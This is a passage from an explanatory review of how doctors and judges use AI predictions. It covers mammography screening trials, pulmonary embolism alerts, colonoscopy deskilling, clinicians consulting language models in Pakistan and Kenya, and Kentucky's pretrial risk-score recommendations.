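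The error rate also determines whether the advice helps overall. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment in which participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Given those figures, an AI that was wrong 30% of the time would still raise accuracy by about 8 points on average. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, so the gain would be smaller.

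The form of the output probably matters too, although none of these experiments varied it on its own. A BI-RADS category is close to a recommendation, so a radiologist can simply adopt it. Radiologists have to combine a probability with their own estimate, and they may underweight it or double-count it. After the 2023 experiment, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output to guard against automation bias. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw such probabilities, and the uncertain ones made their readings worse.

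## Doctors using image-reading AI in routine care

In the experiments above, radiologists read images of past patients, so their answers affected nobody's treatment. In hospitals, doctors use the same tool for years under real time pressure, and later diagnoses provide some check on their decisions. Researchers usually have less control over who sees the AI's output in hospitals, but one large screening trial randomised patients.

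### The Swedish screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to one of two ways of reading their mammograms (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard in European screening. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to reveal the marks only at the end of their own reading.

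Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
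|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial didn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, so that result is weaker than it looks in the table. The trial tested whether the AI group would have at most 20% more interval cancers, and it narrowly met that target, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more.

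Sensitivity was higher in the AI group, which had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light otherwise within two years. Some would have turned up at a later screening, when they were larger, and some might never have harmed anyone. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the lowest-grade pre-invasive cancers did not increase. This suggests finding them early was useful, but only longer follow-up can confirm it.

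### What stayed with the radiologists

At least one radiologist read each scan, and only radiologists could recall a woman for more tests. They could also refer a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together. The program came closest to making a recommendation when it placed a scan in the riskiest 1%. Under the trial's instructions, radiologists were to recall women in this category unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The program put 655 scans in the category, and radiologists recalled women for 38.9% of them.

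The radiologists therefore sent about 400 women home despite the highest possible warning. Hernström and colleagues cite this as evidence that radiologists need to keep the final decision. The follow-up partly supports this view, because the whole AI group had only 82 interval cancers. Even if all 82 had been among these 400 women, more than 300 would have gone without a cancer diagnosis until the next screening. Further tests might still have found slow-growing cancers in some of them. It is also unclear from the trial's figures why radiologists rejected the warnings. They may have seen that a marked area was harmless, or they may have wanted a higher probability of cancer before recalling anyone.

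Radiologists contributed contextual information that the program could not detect in the image. They recalled 169 of the 1,110 women in the AI group because of symptoms the women had reported.

The designers also wanted the program to influence the radiologists, so they showed the risk score early to create what they call a beneficial bias, making radiologists less suspicious of low-risk scans and more suspicious of high-risk ones. Some deference to the score makes sense if the score is accurate, because a faint shadow is more likely to be cancer in a group where cancer is common.

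The trial can't show how much the radiologists added, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. It compared readings by two radiologists with readings by AI and one or two radiologists, and found the combination better at detecting cancer. That could have happened whether the radiologists corrected many of the program's errors or mostly made its results worse. Researchers could use the stored risk scores to work out whom the program would have recalled, but they would run into the selective-labels problem. A woman whom the program would have recalled but the radiologists sent home had no biopsy, and an early cancer might not appear in her records for years. The researchers would then count a correct warning as a false alarm.

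### AI reading alone

Other researchers have measured AI without a radiologist, mostly on stored scans. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine such results and estimated a sensitivity of 73.3% at a specificity of 92.4%. In a group the size of MASAI's AI group, that specificity would mean about 4,000 false alarms, compared with the 772 that occurred when radiologists made the decisions. The comparison is rough because the populations and programs differed. A hospital could also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it would miss more cancers. Accuracy varied so much between studies that Ciurescu and colleagues think a screening program should test a tool on its own patients first rather than rely on the average. They rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

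ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 55,581 women, came closer to a fair test because the program and two radiologists read the same scans independently. According to Ciurescu and colleagues, the AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as the two radiologists, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. But the AI worked alone only in the first reading. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, scans above a set risk score went to a consensus conference, where radiologists could still dismiss the program's false alarms. The trial suggests that AI can replace people in searching for suspicious scans, but does not show whether it can also replace them in deciding whom to recall.

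A Spanish trial with 31,301 women let AI clear low-risk scans without any human reading. Two radiologists read the remaining third or so with AI support, and every scan also received an ordinary double reading for comparison. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy found 15% more cancers, recalled nearly 15% more women, and cut radiologists' overall workload by 64%. The higher detection rate is a net figure, so the program may have missed some cancers among the scans it cleared while more were found among the rest. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a person has to look at every scan. Agarwal and colleagues similarly concluded from chest X-rays that AI alone should handle many of the clearest cases.

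### Radiologists and lung-clot alerts

Screening trials last a year or two, but hospitals keep using the same software for much longer. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Chenhao Tan and Alexander Zentefis studied 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Between 2012 and 2024, 389 radiologists in one US hospital system signed the reports. The system introduced AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022, and the AI's output is available for 53,880 of the scans. The software gives a yes-or-no answer. If it detects a clot, it shows an orange alert and a heat map of the suspicious area. Radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so it mostly served as a second opinion.

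Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive flags and 97% of its negative results. This difference comes largely from how rare clots are, although the researchers conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. Per 10,000 scans, the AI flagged 1,066, and radiologists rejected 174 of those flags. They diagnosed 157 clots among the 8,934 unflagged scans. They therefore disagreed with the AI about equally often in each direction, but because far fewer scans were flagged, the disagreements make up a larger percentage of the flagged group.

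Radiologists seem to differ widely in how often they reject flags. In the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Some of this spread must be chance, because many radiologists saw very few flags. The 44 who read the fewest scans had only 300 between them, which would produce about 30 flags in total, so a single rejection could put one of them among the most sceptical in the hospital system.

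The researchers also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's image of the suspicious area. The quarter who did this least, for 8% of alerts, agreed with 81% of the AI's alerts, as did the quarter who did it most, for 45%. Those in the third quarter, at 26%, agreed with 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least active group ignored the alerts and trusted their own reading, while the most active group examined the evidence and found reasons to disagree.

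### Learning or deference

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned which flags to trust, or they may have gradually stopped checking them. The researchers add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

An invented example shows why the rejection rate can't settle the question. Suppose that 85 of every 100 flags are correct. In the first year, radiologists reject all 15 false flags and 15 correct ones, for 15 errors. In the second year, they reject 12 flags:

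- If they have learned, all 12 may be false. They accept the other three false flags and make only three errors.
- If they have become more deferential, the 12 may be six false flags and six correct ones. They then accept nine false flags as well, and still make 15 errors.

To tell these apart, researchers would need to know whether the rejected and accepted flags were correct in each year. Without that information, they can still find some clues in other parts of the data.

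If radiologists had come to defer to the AI in general, they should have become less willing to diagnose clots it had not flagged. The evidence for this is mixed. The overall rate of such diagnoses stayed at 2–3%, but the median rate per radiologist fell sharply. Among the radiologists who rejected the most flags, the rejection rate dropped from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50%. This doesn't look like steadily growing deference, although small numbers make these extremes unreliable.

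Radiologists rarely find out whether they were right, which makes it hard to learn. When a radiologist rejected a flag, only about one in twenty patients had another scan within 30 days. Radiologists could still learn from the heat maps, colleagues or what happened to the patient later, but feedback was much weaker than in breast screening, where further tests soon show whether a recalled woman has cancer.

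The change may also be partly due to a shift in which radiologists and hospitals were included. The researchers measured time from the first installation in 2019, so the averages for later years include sites that had only recently started using the AI. Radiologists also joined and left, and the average one read these scans in only about 20 separate months. If a sceptical radiologist left, the rejection rate would fall even if nobody had changed their mind. Following the same radiologists at the same site would test this. For now, neither learning nor deference has clear support as an explanation.

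The follow-up scans don't settle whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Of 26 patients for whom a radiologist had rejected the AI's flag, 17 had a second scan that both read as clear, and eight had one in which both saw a clot. Those eight might have had a clot that the radiologist missed, or a new one. When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot the first time, neither the radiologist nor the AI saw one in 26 of 48 follow-up scans. These negative scans don't prove that the radiologist was wrong to override the AI, because clots can dissolve with treatment. Even when both had seen a clot the first time, both saw one again in only 36% of follow-up scans.

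Death rates also can't show whether the growing agreement was harmless. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged after the AI arrived. That is true of one-year mortality, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, a difference more than five times its standard error. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, and far more of its scans came from emergency departments, so the rise isn't evidence that the AI caused harm.

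### Who was right in the disagreements

Shlomit Goldberg-Stein and colleagues at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, checked who was right when the radiologist and the AI disagreed. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that the two agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 scans examined for lung clots. Chest radiologists reviewed the rest and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of cases. The rate was similar whether the radiologist had rejected an AI flag (85.6%) or diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged (89.8%).

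The radiologists clearly corrected some of the AI's errors, since the AI had missed 15% of the confirmed clots. But the 88.7% figure is weak evidence of which of the two is more accurate, because the radiologists had seen the AI's output before they decided. Whenever a correct AI result persuaded them, the case didn't count as a disagreement.

*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy of a clinically deployed* compared an AI's readings of 3,316 patients' scans from 2018 to 2020 with the existing radiology reports. The AI missed 23 clots and raised two false alarms, while the radiologists missed 60 and raised nine. The AI was right in 69 of the 94 disagreements, or 73%. Suppose those radiologists had seen the AI's output and accepted it whenever it was correct. Only 25 disagreements would have remained, and the radiologists would have been right in all of them, even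 though the AI had saved them from 69 errors.

The Northwell figures also leave out errors made by both the AI and the radiologist. Nobody reviewed the scans on which the two agreed, including about 29,000 in which both found no clot. The reported sensitivity of 99.2% for AI-assisted radiologists is based on the assumption that all of these scans were clear. If both had missed a clot in one of every 200, the true figure would be about 95%. Such errors are plausible because a clot that is hard for the AI to see may also be hard for a person to see, and a negative AI result may discourage a radiologist from looking further. The reviewers were also radiologists, so they may make the same mistakes as the colleagues they were judging.

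The earlier results that Goldberg-Stein presented at a conference in December 2024 were more favourable to the AI. Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports the same 32,501 scans and nearly the same agreement rate, with 708 disagreements. The AI was right in 163 of those disagreements (23%), twice the share in the published version.

Neither account explains the change, but the percentages indicate that it occurred among the flags radiologists had rejected. Reviewers upheld about 90 of these in the conference version, while the published figures imply only about 25. The researchers had extracted the radiologists' answers from report templates and checked them with language software, so they may later have found reports in which the radiologist had mentioned the clot. They may also have had some scans reviewed again. The number of clots that only the AI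 caught seems to depend heavily on how researchers classify reports and judge disputed scans.

A more direct comparison measured all three arrangements. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (2026) gives the errors at three centres:

| | Missed clots | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7 | 36 | 43 |
| Radiologists alone | 17 | 12 | 29 |
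| Radiologists with AI | 2 | 5 | 7 |

This is complementarity in the strict sense, and the errors suggest how it arose. The AI rarely missed a clot but often raised false alarms, for example by mistaking lymph nodes for clots. A radiologist can quickly recognise a lymph node that the AI has flagged, but finding a small clot among hundreds of images is harder. The AI therefore helped with the search, and the radiologists corrected its errors using the same images, without needing different values or extra facts about the patient.

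### Detection after doctors get used to AI

If radiologists are there to catch the AI's errors, they need to keep the skill to do so. The clearest warning about losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, reports that the strongest evidence from randomised trials that AI helps is in colonoscopy and breast screening. Those trials measure detection while the AI is on.

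Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI after they had started using it. The 19 experienced doctors worked at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it for only some examinations. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to rely on AI and searched less carefully without it.

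The fall is large, but the study has no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused it. The workload, for example, rose by 74% between the two periods, to 1,382 colonoscopies including those done with AI. Busier doctors may find fewer growths whether or not they have used AI. Even with AI helping, the detection rate was about 25%, below the rate before its introduction. Loss of skill alone wouldn't easily explain that, so the patients or working conditions had probably changed as well. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill, although they could lose a habit of attention that quickly. A stronger study would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres, then compare how doctors at all the centres perform without it.

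MASAI offers a rough check from another field, because the same 16 radiologists read both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide whether to use AI. If using AI had weakened their unaided reading, detection in the control group should have fallen as the trial went on. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Combined with the final totals, those figures imply about 7.2 with AI and 4.5 without among the last 26,000 or so. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the benefit grew because radiologists had more practice with the AI and perhaps trusted it more. The drop in the control group is only about seven cancers and could easily be chance. If it was real, part of the 29% gain in detection came from radiologists getting worse at reading without AI.

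## Physicians consulting language models

Each of the imaging programs above answers a narrow question, such as whether a scan shows a clot. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text, can discuss a whole case. A doctor can type in symptoms and test results and ask for possible diagnoses, further tests or a treatment plan. The doctor therefore has to decide what to ask as well as how far to trust the answer.

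### The first trials

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases either with OpenAI's GPT-4 and their usual reference sources or with the usual sources alone (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Each physician had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, for the final diagnosis and for sensible next steps.

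The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians who had copied its answers would have done better than either group.

The physicians may never have seen the answers GPT-4 gave when it worked alone, so this may not be automation neglect, though it looks like it. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the physicians wrote their own questions, and 16 of the 25 with access used such models less than once a month, if at all. If they asked vague questions and got vague answers, they had no good advice to reject. Goh and colleagues consider this difference in prompting a likely explanation and suggest training doctors to write better prompts or building tested prompts into hospital software.

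The scoring may also have favoured the model. It can list the evidence for and against three diagnoses in seconds, while a doctor short of time may write down only the decisive findings. The 92% comes from only three runs through six cases, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over the unaided physicians is 2 to 30 points.

A later trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, recruited doctors who had already learned to use these models. The 58 who finished averaged 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without. The gain was far larger than in the US trial, but the unaided doctors also scored much lower, and without an untrained group the trial could not show how much the training contributed. The model alone still beat the doctors who used it by 11.5 points, so this trial, like the US one, did not find complementarity.

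Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which a model outperformed physicians on unedited emergency department records, including the sparse notes from early in a patient's visit. Earlier experiments used written cases, which are tidier than real records and might have given the models an advantage.

### Deliberate errors in the advice

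If the model alone scores highest, doctors might do better by deferring to it more, but they would also need to catch its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians catch such mistakes. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, if they wished. Half of them received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

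Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group voluntarily consulted ChatGPT.

The physicians didn't accept every error. Assuming the flawed advice affected only the three cases that contained it, their first choice was still right in about 62% of those cases. Some physicians presumably noticed the error, and others never opened the advice.

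*Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, shows that both groups were to receive AI advice. The comparison therefore measures how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with unaltered advice. As with the wrong suggestions in mammography, it doesn't establish that the physicians trusted the model more than its accuracy warranted. Even the group with flawed advice scored far above the 42.6% of the unaided doctors in the earlier Pakistani trial, though the doctors were different and perhaps the cases were too. The training clearly didn't prevent wrong advice from affecting the physicians, but it may have reduced the effect.

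With 22 physicians in each group, the confidence interval for the fall runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect depends on the six cases and on how subtle the researchers made three sets of errors. Written cases also prevent physicians from examining the patient, asking another question or calling the previous clinic, which is much of what a doctor could contribute. The physicians have no contextual information that the model lacks, so the trial tests only whether they can correct its errors using the same text.

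### A confidence signal from other models

A hospital could try to help physicians recognise wrong advice by telling them how accurate the model was on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), or by adding a colour-coded signal showing several other models' confidence in each piece of advice.

The benchmark figure is the same for every patient, so it can only help a doctor decide how much to trust the model in general. Because the colour can differ between cases, it can direct the doctor's attention to a particular answer.

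In the economists' terms, the colour is another prediction, of how likely the first is to be wrong. It doesn't indicate how bad a missed disease or a needless treatment would be. It may help doctors use their own knowledge if a warning makes them reread the case and find the mistake. But they may just discard the advice that the other models rate as likely to be wrong and accept the rest. The models are then checking the advice, and a hospital could program the same rule into its software.

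Average scores can't distinguish these possibilities, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 of 100 pieces of advice are wrong and doctors without a signal catch eight of them, leaving 12 errors. The other models flag 15 of the 20, and doctors then catch 12 of those 15. The other five errors carry a reassuring colour:

- If doctors check these as carefully as before, they catch two of the five, and six errors remain in total.
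- If the colour persuades them to stop checking, they catch none, and eight errors remain.

Doctors' scores can improve even if they have become worse at finding errors that the machines miss. To detect this, researchers would have to compare how often doctors catch wrong advice marked with a reassuring colour and how often they catch the same advice with no colour. Without that comparison, a higher average score would show that the second machine check works, but not that the doctors had become better at checking.

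Models trained on similar text may also share mistakes, in which case the signal will be falsely reassuring. Experiments with planted errors may understate this problem, because models can probably spot an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one they tend to make themselves.

Still, the obvious alternatives to an outside check look weak. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a 2026 comparison of ChatGPT with intensive-care specialists, found that the model's confidence score did not reliably indicate accuracy. Explanations don't consistently help either, and according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

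### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for about three years and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. In 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, which sends a clinician's notes to GPT-4o and returns advice. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get the advice.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used this version. In 62% of the visits, the clinician changed nothing in response to the advice. The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 of these (58%) it appeared in the final notes. The clinician's own first notes had raised a safety concern in 547 visits, and the advice led to a full or partial correction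 in only 118 of these (22%). The researchers conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

Inertia could explain part of this difference. When the researchers audited the harmful advice they had rated most serious, they found that most of it consisted of omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who never read the advice would therefore appear to have followed harmful advice in these cases, and to have rejected helpful advice when the tool offered a useful correction.

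In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that checks notes automatically as the clinician fills them in. It displays green for no concern, yellow for optional advice and red for a serious problem. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can leave their decision unchanged. Penda's staff decided what counts as red. They included missing vital signs but were more lenient about incomplete patient histories, because acting on all of those alerts would have required too much change in how the clinics work. Deciding what counts as red is judgment in the economists' sense, but people exercised it once, when they wrote the model's instructions, rather than at each visit.

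*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits after Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the new version of AI Consult. Outside physicians rated a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

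The alerts had little effect at first. In the opening weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed them how their own rates compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% after coaching began.

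Pressure on reviewers to agree with a model can therefore accompany better decisions if the model is usually right. Under that pressure, reviewers can also learn to clear alerts they should have ignored. When a diagnosis alert stayed red, the outside physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits, so more than half of those overrides may have been reasonable. They also found one in about 20% of visits that ended with a green mark.

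The size of the improvement is uncertain. OpenAI, which supplies the model, funded the research and took part in the analysis. The physician reviewers saw only written notes, so better record-keeping could look like better care. When two reviewers rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance.

### Patient outcomes

Fewer errors in the notes should eventually mean healthier patients, but the evidence for better health is weaker than the evidence for fewer errors. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Korom and colleagues could not distinguish this difference from chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

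A second trial, with funding from the Gates Foundation and no OpenAI role in the analysis, mainly measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

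Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably changed because patients were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

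Clinicians with AI Consult again wrote better notes. Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as great with AI Consult as without it, for both diagnosis and treatment plan. These improvements may have had little effect on outcomes because most primary care patients recover anyway. If reviewers find treatment errors in about half of visits but treatment fails for only 2% of patients, most of those errors cause no harm that a two-week follow-up can detect.

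The same physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of these, the clinician had followed the advice fully or in part, since there were only 232 outright refusals. Counting only refusals would therefore miss most of the responses the physicians considered unjustified. However, the physicians worked from records and may not have known about a good reason for departing from the advice, such as a patient's refusal to take a test.

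Clinicians can also respond to an alert by gathering new information. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which an alert led Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, to listen to an infant's heart. She heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The model could not examine the child, and Njeri believes she would have sent the child home without the alert. One case can't establish an average benefit, but this kind of cooperation can't happen when clinicians work from written cases.

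Clinicians elsewhere have responded very differently to advice. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* reports that health workers at two clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan before seeing a model's feedback, then changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), Tao and colleagues found that specialists' notes were much the same whether or not a chatbot had assisted with the consultation. They take this as strong evidence that the specialists didn't copy the chatbot, but it is equally consistent with the chatbot having had no influence on their decisions.

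### Diagnosis and the choice of treatment

A diagnosis is a prediction, while the choice of treatment also depends on the patient's values. The US trial and the Pakistani trials measured diagnosis, although their scoring gave some credit for choosing sensible further tests. At Penda, reviewers rated diagnosis and treatment separately, and both improved.

In a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), cardiologists who used a language model wrote better treatment plans, but their diagnoses did not clearly improve. Nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 past patients with suspected inherited heart disease, either alone or with help from AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. Specialists who didn't know which assessments had used AMIE preferred the treatment plans made with it in 45.8% of cases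 and those made without it in 29.9%. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assessments with AMIE and 24.3% without it.

The cardiologists also contributed context. When two tests gave different values for how well a patient's heart was pumping, AMIE's assessment was that one must be wrong. The patient's chart showed that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests. But the randomised comparison didn't test AMIE by itself, so it can't show whether such corrections made the cardiologist and AMIE together better than AMIE alone.

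In all of these trials, a better treatment plan means one that other doctors rated more highly. Korom and colleagues asked their reviewers to look for treatment that suited the individual and followed guidelines, but the reviewers had no separate record of what each patient wanted. Two patients with the same infection may reasonably choose different treatments if one fears side effects and the other can't afford another day off work. A reviewer who sees only the diagnosis and the prescription can't tell whether the clinician considered the patient's priorities. Researchers could ask patients about their priorities before the visit, then check whether clinicians, with and without AI advice, treated patients with the same condition differently when their priorities differed.

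## Judges with bail risk scores

A judge who sets bail can make two kinds of error, and they harm different people. Jailing a defendant who would have caused no trouble takes away that person's liberty, while releasing one who then attacks a neighbour harms the neighbour. The judge therefore can't ask one person to weigh both harms, as a doctor can ask a patient how much they fear an operation. Many American judges now receive a statistical prediction about the defendant, but they still have to weigh these harms themselves.

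### What the score predicts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms for releasing the person before trial. The judge can release them on a promise to return, add conditions such as supervision, or demand money, called bail. People who cannot pay stay in jail. The law generally requires judges to set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe.

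A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. Researchers call both of these misconduct. The score usually comes from a simple checklist. Kentucky's added points for factors such as an earlier missed court date, a pending case or a serious charge, up to a total of 24. These tools predict only moderately well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, compared with 0.85 for the AI in the chest X-ray experiment.

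The score ranks defendants by risk, but it doesn't determine how many to release. In early 2011, Kentucky's judges demanded no money in 32% of cases. The legislature then recommended the same for everyone with fewer than 14 points, which covered 90% of cases. A recommendation that matched the judges' existing practice would have set the cut-off at 4 points. Both cut-offs use the same predictions, so choosing between them requires judgment in the economists' sense.

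### A recommendation without a new prediction

Courts usually introduce a score together with advice based on it, so researchers can't tell which of the two changed judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately. From March 2011 to June 2013, the state calculated its score the same way. A court officer telephoned the judge after each arrest and could mention the defendant's risk level, which was low, moderate or high. On 8 June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

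*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses about 131,000 of these cases to isolate the effect of the recommendation. Before the law took effect, judges were lenient in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards, that rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, where little changed. Judges still required money bail in roughly half the cases where the law recommended against it.

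A second comparison looks only at defendants near the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is almost as risky as someone with 14, but judges received a recommendation only for the first. After the law, judges were lenient 12.7 percentage points more often just below the cut-off than just above it. Part of that gap had other causes, since defendants with 13 points were also labeled "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer of them had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% leniency rate just above the cut-off.

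The new law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated how many by looking at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 points after, which suggests judges had already used the label in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40%.

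The weakness of this calculation is that the period before the law lasted less than three months, which makes the estimate imprecise. A simpler check supports the result. Judges hardly need a score to see that a defendant with a minor charge and no risk factors is low risk, yet leniency towards these defendants also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Blame as a reason to agree

If the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant, something else must have changed their decisions. Albright proposes that a recommendation to release lets judges share the blame for a mistake with whoever wrote the recommendation. The mistake is public when a judge releases someone who commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, because a person in jail has no chance to prove it. The selective-labels problem therefore gives judges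 a reason to be harsh, as well as making them hard to evaluate.

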